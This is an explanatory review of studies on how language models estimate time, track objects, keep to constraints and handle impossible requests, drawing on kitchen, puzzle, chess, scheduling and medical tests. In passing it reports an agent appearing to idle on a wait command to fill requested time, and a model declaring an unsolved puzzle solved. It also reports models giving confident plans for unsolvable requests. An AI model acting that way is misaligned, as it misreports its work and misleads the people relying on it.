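Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested part of this explanation in 4,100 sessions by changing whose time they asked about. Claude Fable 5's estimates for "a skilled human professional" were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the answers by only about 10%, so small changes in wording don't explain the difference. Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code, would take itself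 480 minutes and a person 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work.

The models estimated that they would finish long tasks in roughly a tenth of the time a human would need, but that short tasks would take them about as long as a human. Their forecasts were furthest above the actual times for short tasks. This fits the idea that models start from a human duration and reduce it by too little, or not at all.

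But the evidence is indirect. A model's estimate might instead be based on the right steps but the wrong speed for writing them, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities. Human timescales also don't explain why OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B tended to underestimate.

### An instruction against timelines

Anthropic at one point told its coding agent not to estimate how long work would take. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy of the agent's instructions as of 9 December 2025, has a section headed "Planning without timelines" that forbids suggestions such as "this will take 2-3 weeks" and leaves scheduling to the user. The section gives no reason, but a user who reads "2-3 weeks" may put off work that the agent could do that afternoon.

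Other copies are worded differently. *Doing Tasks*, a copy from April 2026, tells the agent only to "avoid" time estimates. The version in *Claude Code*, an undated guide, says "never" and covers both the agent's own work and projects that users are planning.

Anthropic may have since removed the instruction on time estimates, but this is unconfirmed. It cut the Claude Code instructions by 80% because its Fable 5 models work better with fewer of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. *Anthropic's 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* (Ashley, 2026) dates the announcement to 24 July 2026. In any case, when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 for forecasts in Claude Code, it gave a number for 216 of the 222 tasks, so it will usually answer a direct question.

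Leaving durations out of a plan prevents wrong estimates of them. A checker can still test whether the steps are in a workable order, but not whether they fit before a deadline. The user has to supply the missing durations, and may know less than the model about how long the work takes.

### Working for a set time

Users can also set the duration, for example by asking an agent to improve a report for an hour. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to work on every task for three different lengths of time, in separate runs. The requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and the longest for each task was typically 16 times the shortest. A run counted as on time if it lasted between 95% and 105% of the requested time.

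| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical miss | Increase in runtime for a request 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

Working for a set time is a different skill from forecasting how long a task will take. An agent can stop on time by checking a clock as it works, even if it doesn't know how long the task needs. To forecast, it has to allow for steps it has not taken yet, including failed attempts and slow tools. Astra missed requested durations by a factor of only 1.18, but its forecasts of its own runtime were off by a factor of 2.9. Fable 5.1 was the best of the three at forecasting and by far the worst at working for a set time.

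Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to require. It usually ran past the shortest time requested for a task and stopped before the longest, with a median runtime of 0.3 times the longest request. The requested time affected its runtime more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one programming contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

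The program around the model made much less difference than the model itself. The researchers ran Fable 5.1 in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, and Astra still followed the requested times far more closely. In Codex, Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question, but it reasoned for 10 minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15.

An agent can finish on time without using all of that time productively. In 14 of the 158 runs whose activity the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait. In 74, it went back over work it had already done. Re-checking can be useful, but judging by the scores, the extra time often achieved little. Astra worked about 12 times as long on a task's longest request as on its shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks.

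Keeping more closely to the requested time would sometimes have helped, too. Fable 5.1 scored 36% on a computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour.

The distinction matters when a schedule gives an agent from 9:00 to 10:00 to write a report that someone will then present. The agent must stop by 10:00, and the report must be finished by then. Good timekeeping ensures only the first. The test is an imperfect guide even to that, because the researchers told agents to work for a "full" period. Running slightly over is a reasonable way to follow that instruction but would miss a deadline, and Astra ran more than 5% over in about a third of its runs. The researchers also used only one wording of the request and ran each agent once for each duration.

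### How much time has passed

Estimates of time already spent depend heavily on whether the conversation contains clock readings. The models Garikaparthi tested had none when they were asked about tasks they had just finished. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. In a small test of six longer tasks with tools, GPT-4o underestimated instead, giving "30 seconds" for work that had taken ten minutes.

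Coding agents normally have more evidence of elapsed time, since test reports, file listings and logs all contain times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 23 finished tasks from each agent and asked twice, under several conditions, how long the work had taken. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that reported the elapsed time. With only the session's ordinary records, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed the timestamps, other time cues and the model's hidden reasoning, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable 5.1.

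Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Without those questions, the errors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable 5.1. When the time cues were removed, Astra at first declined to give a number in 29 of its 46 answers, which was sensible without that evidence. The researchers then asked for a best guess, so the scores include guesses that Astra gave only after a second request.

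When an agent estimates its runtime, it may partly be judging how much text it has produced. In an earlier study of 200 runs in each program, the number of events in the record correlated with the true runtime slightly more strongly than the agent's own estimates did. The correlations were 0.91 for events and 0.86 for estimates in Claude Code, and 0.52 and 0.48 in Codex.

Agents that work together can also copy each other's estimates. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes records from AI Village, a project in which several agents share a computer environment. After an agent had seen another's estimate, its own was typically within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. One agent that had worked for 74 minutes claimed "80+ minutes". A second agent confirmed this within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it. Agreement among agents on a duration is therefore weak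 evidence that they are right.

Losing track of time over weeks, rather than minutes, can make a plan impossible. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on invented conversations in Chinese about appointments. In one, a user has booked a health check for 6 May and saved notes about fasting beforehand. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to spend the evening. Advice to fast for a check the next morning would be useless, because the appointment was a month ago.

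The models could call a tool that gave the date. When they did not check the date, 31 of 32 answers were wrong. When they did, they still treated the appointment as upcoming in 42 of 92 answers. The rate varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 answers, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21.

In 116 of 346 responses from the tests in which models had the date and showed their reasoning, the model stated in its reasoning that the appointment had passed but still advised the user to prepare for it, so failing to notice the date was not the main problem. The mistake was no less common after a longer absence. When Su and colleagues put the result of a date check into the conversation themselves, models treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 answers after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days.

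The mistake disappeared when the researchers stated outright that the appointment date had passed. But 102 of 189 answers then contained wording associated with a completed appointment, and nothing in the conversation showed whether the user had attended. The researchers found this wording with a simple word search, so some of it may have been hedged. An answer that assumes the appointment took place could lead a user who missed it to wait for results that will never come.

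## Objects in two places and steps that cannot be carried out

A plan with accurate times can still fail because something it needs is in the wrong place. In the invented care plan, for example, a step takes the insulin pen from the travel bag when the pen is in the fridge.

### How a plan loses track of an object

Some plans use an object before anyone has fetched it. In the simulated kitchen that Lu and colleagues built, models wrote plans that called for slicing a lemon without first picking up a knife. Adding one step usually fixes this kind of fault.

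Other plans move an object and later treat it as if it were still in its original place. The care plan made this mistake if the insulin pen started the day in the travel bag. Robots face the same problem between tasks. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot makes its own map of the room out of date by completing its first plan. Scanning the room again only partly solves this, because the moved object may be out of sight or the robot may not recognize it as the same object.

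A plan can also put one object in two places at once. Suppose a family has only one phone charger. Their travel plan puts it in the suitcase on Friday evening, lists it on the bedside table overnight, and sends the suitcase to the station at 6:00 on Saturday. A program that tracks one location per object will catch this error only if it treats the bedside line as a statement of where the charger is. If it treats the line as an instruction to move the charger, the plan passes the check and the charger is left behind.

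### When an item can be in two places

A plan can correctly list an item in two places if there are two of that item. Someone might keep one pack of blood pressure tablets in the kitchen cupboard and another in a travel bag. A plan containing "the tablets are in the cupboard" and later "take the tablets from the bag" is correct for that person but wrong for someone with only one pack. A reader can't tell whether the plan is wrong without knowing how many packs there are.

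With a quantity, a program can check the total. After every step,

(packs in all locations) = (packs at the start) + (packs bought) − (packs finished or thrown away)

If a person has two packs and the plan puts one in the cupboard, one in the bag and one in the bathroom, the plan is wrong because that makes three. Any two of those locations would be possible together, so counting the packs doesn't show which of the three is the mistake.

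Sometimes counting the packs is not enough, and each one needs a label. Suppose one of the two packs has expired, and the plan is to throw it away on Monday and take a tablet from the bag on Tuesday. The total is correct throughout, but Tuesday's step is possible only if the expired pack was the one in the cupboard.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat two items as one. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave two models short texts about objects in numbered boxes. In one set of 300 texts, two boxes each held an item with the same name, such as a pill, and the text described removing the item from one box. CodeLlama-13B also left the item out of the other box in 56% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 27%. The models seem to mark the pill itself as removed, rather than the pill in one particular box. A model with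 this fault could take an expired pack of medicine off the cupboard list and then wrongly report that the travel bag had none.

In another set of texts, an object was removed from one box and then put in a different one. CodeLlama-13B's answers omitted the object from its new box in 62% of cases, compared with 1% for Llama 3.1 70B. Both models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out any reasoning, so newer models may do much better on all of these texts.

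### Cooking plans in a simulated kitchen

Lu and colleagues measured errors of this kind in longer plans. They took cooking instructions from the websites wikiHow and Instructables, had GPT-5.4 extract the actions and objects, and corrected the results by hand. Their kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, which allow about 46,800 plausible combinations. The 100 tasks range from yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes and average 26.6 actions each. Every object has a number that identifies which egg or bowl a step refers to.

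Six models received the rules and starting locations and wrote a complete plan for each task without seeing the result of any step. A program then counted every precondition that did not hold, continuing through the plan even after a step failed. At the end, it checked the kitchen for latent failures, which are problems that do not prevent any step from being carried out, such as contaminated food or a stove left on. Some latent failures are irreversible, meaning that no later step could fix them.

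The table shows the share of each model's plans with at least one failure of each kind.

| Model | No failures | Impossible steps | Latent failures | Irreversible failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1% | 99% | 46% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 45% |

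The tests took place in March 2026. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, so both models could probably have scored higher.

A checker that tested only preconditions would have passed many faulty plans. GPT-5.4 wrote 26 plans with no impossible steps, but 13 of them had a latent failure. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 34 such plans, and 17 had a latent failure.

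GPT-5.4 had the most plans with latent failures, at 56, but in 32 of them a later step could have fixed every latent failure, for example by turning off the stove. Claude Opus 4.6 had 29 such plans, but 28 of them had at least one irreversible latent failure. GPT-5.4 was therefore slightly less likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to do lasting damage.

### What went wrong in the kitchen

The most common impossible steps broke the rule that the agent could hold only one object at a time. Models often had it pick up an egg while it was still holding a bowl. These steps were mistakes because the prompt stated the rule, but a human cook could follow some of these plans by using both hands.

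Other impossible steps came from poor state tracking. Models poured from containers that were already empty, or took objects from places they were no longer in, as in the care plan. They also tried to open a fridge that was already open, a step a person could simply ignore. A few plans used objects that did not exist in the kitchen or included unsuitable actions, such as chopping a liquid.

Most latent failures came from contamination that spread by contact, as with the unwashed chopping board. In one of GPT-5.4's plans, the agent handled raw bacon, touched the bread with unwashed hands and never turned off the stove. Models also left out precautions that recipes rarely mention. Some of these precautions are debatable. For example, the program requires cooks to wash dirty eggshells before cracking the eggs, which many people never do.

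### Correcting a plan and predicting each step

Lu and colleagues tried two prompt changes to reduce these failures. In the self-correction test, a model wrote a plan and then revised it using a checklist that covered object locations, preconditions, food safety, appliances and missing steps. In the prediction test, before committing to each step, the model had to work out the state by considering what the agent was holding, which containers were open, what the step would change and whether it would create a hazard. The model got no feedback from the checking program in either test.

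| Model | Plans with no failures: original | After self-correction | With prediction | Failures per plan: original | After self-correction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 35% | 54% | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 44% | 52% | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 27% | 24% | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 2% | 26% | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 |
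| Qwen3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 |

Self-correction worked well for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but increased the number of failures per plan for Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3. It also raised the share of plans with at least one irreversible failure from 20% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 36% to 40% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 34% to 39% for Qwen3.5.

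Prediction reduced the failures per plan for all six models, but the number of usable plans from Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3 barely changed, and their plans still averaged more than five failures each. Gemini 3 Flash made fewer impossible steps in total, but the share of its plans with at least one rose from 66% to 75%.

Even for the strongest models, more plans had a latent failure with prediction than after self-correction. The share was 17% with prediction and 14% after self-correction for GPT-5.4, and 20% and 16% for Claude Opus 4.6. But self-correction left many more impossible steps, so fewer of its plans were free of failures overall.

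Extra reasoning may account for some of the gains from prediction. For those runs, Lu and colleagues also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and turned on Claude Opus 4.6's extended thinking. But DeepSeek V3.2 improved a great deal with no change in its settings. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 each half of the prompt separately:

| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Impossible steps per plan | Latent failures per plan |
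|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| State tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Safety checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

State tracking reduced only the impossible steps, and the safety checks mainly reduced latent failures. Extra reasoning alone would not produce this pattern, so the instructions themselves must have made a difference.

Both prompts named the hazards to look for, including raw meat and appliances left on, so they might not help with unlisted hazards. A care plan would need its own list, with items such as keeping spare insulin cool.

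Telling the model what happened after each step had mixed results. With ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, GPT-5.4's impossible steps fell to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The model got immediate feedback from the kitchen about impossible steps but no warning of contamination. GPT-5.4 also took extra steps to recover from errors, which created more opportunities for latent failures.

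### Sliding tiles without tools

Solving a sliding-tile puzzle requires knowing only a few rules, unlike planning a meal, which requires some knowledge of food and kitchens. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty square in a 3-by-3 grid. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. Any solvable starting position can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

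*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on the same 50 random puzzles, without code or other tools. Each prompt contained the rules alone, the rules with worked examples, or the rules with examples of a systematic search.

GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles with the search examples and 22% with the ordinary worked examples. There were only 50 puzzles, so the model's true success rate with the search examples could be from about 19% to 44%. GPT-5-mini solved 8% from the rules alone and did worse with examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in 150 attempts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

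A move was invalid if it slid a tile that was not next to the empty square or pushed a tile off the board. Invalid moves were the main reason that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B failed. One of Gemini's answers shows how this happened. Gemini wrote out the board after each move, and its first seven boards were correct. The eighth move slid tile 6 up or down the left-hand column into the empty square, but in Gemini's version tile 2 moved as well:

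| Row | Actual board | Gemini's board |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1, 3 | empty, 1, 3 |
| Middle | empty, 4, 7 | 2, 4, 7 |
| Bottom | 6, 5, 8 | 6, 5, 8 |

Gemini then slid tile 1 into the top left corner, which was impossible because tile 2 was still there. It continued from its incorrect board and reported the puzzle as solved.

Schepanowski and Ling let models try again from the last valid board. Gemini made two valid moves and then slid tile 2 diagonally, which the rules forbid. Given no explanation of the error, it began its next attempt with the same move.

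More attempts helped overall. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68% when it had up to three more attempts and was told what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was. It took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini never got above 18%, and both could reach that rate just by continuing from the last valid board, with no explanation.

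The scoring counted any return to an earlier arrangement of the tiles as a failure, even though a sequence that repeats an arrangement can still reach the goal. The prompt with only the rules did not prohibit such repeats and stated that any valid solution was acceptable.

This rule also affected the final test, in which a program listed the valid moves and the model chose one at a time. No model solved a puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier arrangement every time, while GPT-5-mini usually reached the limit of 50 moves. In each turn, the model saw only the current board, the valid moves and the previous move, so it had no record of the earlier arrangements it had to avoid. The result is evidence of poor planning under those conditions, but not of losing track of the tiles, because the program tracked them for the model.

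### Illegal chess moves

A model can choose an impossible step even when it has no earlier steps to remember. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, described a single chess position in text and asked for the best move. They used 500 positions of each of these kinds:

- familiar positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players;
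- less familiar positions, which result from ten random moves by each side;
- random positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The table shows the share of illegal moves from two models at their lowest reasoning settings in March 2026. An answer without a readable move counted as illegal.

| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
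| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, excluding answers that hit the length limit | 2.2% | 16.8% | 54.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 72.0% failure rate is misleading. The prompt asked for a move and a short explanation in a fixed format, but on 200 of the 500 random positions Claude began by reasoning in ordinary prose and ran into a 1,024-token limit. Those answers account for about 197 of its 360 failures. Claude failed on 54.3% of the other 300 positions, but that isn't a clean estimate either, because the positions on which it wrote at length may have been harder.

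More reasoning greatly reduced illegal moves. GPT-5, tested in autumn 2025, made illegal moves in at least 70% of random positions with minimal reasoning and in at most 30% with moderate reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues do not give the second rate exactly, but the limit follows from their scores. Each move received a penalty from 0 to 1,000, with 1,000 for every illegal move, and GPT-5's average penalty on random positions with moderate reasoning was 299.

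The rules are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues conclude that models do not apply them reliably in unfamiliar ones. But the random positions may be harder as well as less familiar. In one example, White is in check, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning overlooked the check. The researchers acknowledge that the three kinds of position differ in more than familiarity. They did not test other ways of describing the board.

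Illegal moves also occur in full games. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from early 2026 play one another without a list of legal moves. A model that made an invalid move was told only that the move was invalid, and had three more chances before it lost the game. Weaker models made more illegal moves as games went on, even though the models received the current position every turn and did not have to reconstruct it from memory. The increase may be because later positions are less familiar than openings, or because the list of past moves gets longer.

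Models have to track the board themselves when they discuss moves that nobody has played yet. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examined written commentary on chess games and found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, often put pieces on the wrong squares. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly described the current position correctly, but the continuations they suggested became inconsistent after several moves. Tools that reported the position and checked whether moves were legal removed most of these errors, and the remaining mistakes were mainly tactical.

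Giving models a list of legal moves also helps. In *ChessArena* (2025), the list almost eliminated illegal moves and improved results overall. However, models that do not reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-V3, often picked a move from the list without analysing the position, and sometimes chose a better move when they had no list. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), some models chose an illegal move even after requesting and receiving the list.

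## Contradictory statements and answers to requests that have no solution

A language model can contradict itself when answering simple questions about the order of two things, even though these questions don't require it to write a plan or track a board.

### Points on a line

In June 2025, Lin and colleagues published a test of the kind of contradiction described in the first section, where A is left of B and B is left of C, yet C is between A and B.

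The researchers asked 12 models to compare every pair in a set of objects, such as 20 artworks by release date. They asked about each pair in both orders, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 questions. Each answer becomes an arrow from the earlier object to the later one. If all the answers are compatible, the objects can stand in a line with every arrow pointing forward. If not, some arrows must point backward, and for N objects

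inconsistency = (number of backward arrows) / (N(N − 1)/2)

A model that always answered "before" would score 100% for inconsistency, because its two answers about each pair would conflict. Finding the order with the fewest backward arrows takes too long for large sets, so the researchers use an approximation that can overstate a model's inconsistency.

In two other tasks, the prompt gave enough facts to determine every answer, so the score is the error rate. One task used a fictional map that gave each place's position relative to the place before it, and the other used a family tree of 11 people. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

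| Model | Artworks, inconsistency | Recent people's births, inconsistency | Map, east–west errors | Family tree, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 26.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% | 72.7% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 63.0% | 70.4% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 27.0% | 76.2% | 68.6% |
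| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4% | 64.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's score on artworks corresponds to seven backward arrows. GPT-4o made no errors on the map when the prompt gave coordinates, so its 72.7% came from having to add up the steps from place to place. Models also made mistakes with negative longitudes, and sometimes swapped the two objects in a comparison without reversing the result.

Each prompt contained one question and none of the model's earlier answers, so the scores may overstate how often a model would contradict itself within one text.

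Lin and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the answers. One finds a good order and reverses every backward arrow. The other gives each object i a position x_i on a line and adds a penalty for each claim that i comes before j:

max(0, 1 + x_i − x_j)

The penalty is zero only if j is at least one unit after i. A program then shifts the positions to reduce the total penalty. When the researchers took the true order of the US states and reversed a few claims at random, this method recovered almost all of the true order.

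Both methods remove every contradiction, but neither identifies which answers were true. After repair, GPT-4o's map of the states resembled the real one, while Qwen2-7B's was close to random. Teaching small models the underlying facts didn't fix their inconsistency. After extra training, Qwen2-7B gave correct birth dates for 65% of the recent people, up from 40%, but its inconsistency on the same people rose by 12 percentage points. Llama 3 8B also learned many more dates, but its inconsistency hardly changed.

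### A cause that came after its effect

An explanation, like a timetable, can be impossible because it puts events in the wrong order, such as a cause after its effect. In September 2025, Peter Farag, a physician, gave eight models an invented case. A woman with asthma and recent weight gain starts coughing. She then goes to a check-up, forgets to mention the cough, and leaves with a prescription for enalapril, a blood pressure drug. Farag asked the models what had triggered the cough and told them to ask questions until they were confident.

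Dry cough is a well-known side effect of drugs like enalapril. But the woman could not have forgotten to mention a cough that had not started, so the drug cannot be the trigger. Farag shared the results on LinkedIn, and Polevikov (2026) reported them, along with a second round from March 2026, in *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs*.

In September, all eight models attributed the cough to enalapril, and none asked a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so after stating that the cough began before the first dose. Similarly, models in an earlier section noted that an appointment had passed but still advised the user to prepare for it. Some of the eight models recommended stopping enalapril, which would leave the patient's high blood pressure untreated.

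In March, Farag gave the same prompt to 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was always right, Grok 4.20 was sometimes right, and the other 11, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, always failed. At least one newer model avoided the mistake, but the two rounds tested different sets of models, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of improvement.

Polevikov also reports that Grok, which has several copies of itself debate the answer, did better when the debate lasted longer. The reported success rates over 40 runs were 2.5% for debates under 33 seconds and 97.5% for longer ones. These figures cannot both be success rates, because a 2.5% rate would require all 40 runs to be in the shorter group, leaving none in the longer one. They may instead be shares of all the runs.

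Farag's intended answer was silent reflux, in which stomach acid reaches the throat without causing heartburn, but asthma can also cause a cough, so the case does not settle the diagnosis. The order of events rules out only enalapril as the cause. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, a summary of the test, calls it informal and says that it does not establish how clinical AI systems compare. One prompt also can't show how often models reverse cause and effect.

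### Dropping an earlier constraint

Contradictions can also arise over the course of a conversation. Suppose a user says at the start that Bob cannot work on Tuesday, then adds several other constraints, and the model's latest schedule puts Bob on Tuesday. The schedule is internally consistent and the user's constraints are all compatible, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the schedule with the first message.

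In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) calls this drift and measures it with a test named DRIFT-Bench. Its 816 problems involve solving logic puzzles, scheduling events or seating guests around a table. Each conversation has four to ten turns, and each turn adds one to three constraints. A solver confirmed that a feasible answer existed at every turn.

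A program keeps a list of the constraints so far. Kawada counts a contradiction when the constraints on the list cannot all hold, and drift when they can all hold but the model's answer breaks one. In one version of the test, the model received feedback on its errors and had up to two more attempts at each turn.

| Model | Correct turns, no feedback | Correct turns, with feedback | Remaining errors: drift | Remaining errors: contradiction |
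|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 3,970 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 38.2% | 3,438 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 68.7% | 1,774 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 62.7% | 2,115 | 2 |

Drift made up 98% to 100% of the errors that remained after feedback, partly because the study was designed so that the users' constraints were always compatible. The list could become contradictory only if the program recorded a constraint that the user had not given. Real users change their minds and contradict themselves, which would make contradictory lists more common.

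Kawada concludes that models forget earlier commitments, but some of the results point to a different cause. Listing every constraint in the prompt should help a model that forgets, but it raised accuracy by only 2 or 3 points for two models and lowered it by about as much for the other two. With feedback, gpt-oss-120b was right on 87% of scheduling turns but only 36% of seating turns, although the seating problems had slightly fewer constraints and the conversations were about as long. The model may often have had every constraint available and still failed to find an arrangement that satisfied them all.

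Accuracy also dropped as conversations went on. With feedback, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth. Some decline is unavoidable, because an answer on the tenth turn has to satisfy many more constraints. All four models have open weights, and Kawada did not test the leading commercial models of the time.

### When a model judges its own output

Many systems ask a model to check what it has just written. This works only if the model applies the same standard when writing and when checking. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (June 2026), Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. In each of 3,951 trials, a model wrote something that was required to have a certain property, then judged whether it did.

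For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then judged that the line did not have all of them. In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered it. The researchers adjusted for lucky guesses with

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

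A model can score high and still be unreliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes and found that the more consistent models repeated more of them. One possible reason is that a model that misunderstands a concept in the same way both times will approve its own error. Another is that some models tend to approve whatever they are shown, which raises their agreement scores. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully separate this tendency from consistency.

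The link between consistency and medical mistakes comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, mistakes were no more common with the concepts it applied most consistently than with the others. The result is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own plan as a check, but it is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes.

### Why conflicting requirements invite an impossible answer

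A correct answer was possible in the cases so far, but some requests contradict themselves. In the earlier example of a ward with two nurses, Ana has Tuesday off and both Tuesday shifts need cover, so no roster is feasible. A model that writes one anyway must give Ben both shifts, call Ana in on her day off or leave a shift empty, and any of the resulting rosters would look ordinary.

Instructions may conflict because of a single detail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes 444 tests with provably incompatible writing instructions. One type asks for exactly three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. Each instruction is reasonable on its own, and a three-letter word would remove the conflict. Since no text can satisfy both, the test shows which instruction a model fails to follow.

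Showing that a request can't be met also requires a different kind of reasoning, because the model must rule out every plan rather than find one that works. Training can add to the difficulty by rewarding attempts more than refusals, as described in a later section.

*BSBench* (Erziev, June 2025) contains 40 impossible requests that need only school-level knowledge to recognize. One is for a program that draws a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8, which cannot exist because 1 + 4 is less than 8. Another is for a route from Mongolia to Kazakhstan that crosses only one border, but the two countries do not share a border. All nine models tested, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, often failed to say clearly that the request was impossible.

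The prompts made this harder by telling models to solve the task in one go, without clarification, and to end with a line giving the final answer. Erziev also altered existing multiple-choice science questions by replacing the correct option with a meaningless phrase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated a result that matched none of the remaining options, flagged a possible error in the question, and still chose the closest option. A model can therefore detect a problem and still give an impossible answer because the format has no place for an objection. But the 40 requests came from one person and 25 of them are mathematical, so the results provide little evidence about scheduling.

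### Recognizing that no plan exists

Planning problems that are provably unsolvable allow a more exact test, which needs two figures:

- recognition rate = (unsolvable problems declared impossible) / (all unsolvable problems)
- false refusal rate = (solvable problems declared impossible) / (all solvable problems)

A model that refused everything would have a perfect recognition rate and be useless.

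*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, October 2024) reported both contradictory statements and answers to unsolvable problems. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, on 100 block-stacking problems, each made unsolvable by an added goal. The model recognized 27 as unsolvable, gave an empty plan for 19, and gave a full plan, necessarily wrong, for the other 54. In one case it justified its plan by stating that block a was "on" block c because a was on b and b was on c.

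The researchers also replaced the names of the blocks and actions with random strings. On 100 unsolvable and 600 solvable problems disguised this way, o1-preview recognized 16% of the unsolvable ones and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible, so 69 of its 85 "impossible" verdicts were wrong. A problem it called impossible was only slightly more likely to be unsolvable (19%) than one picked at random from the set (14%).

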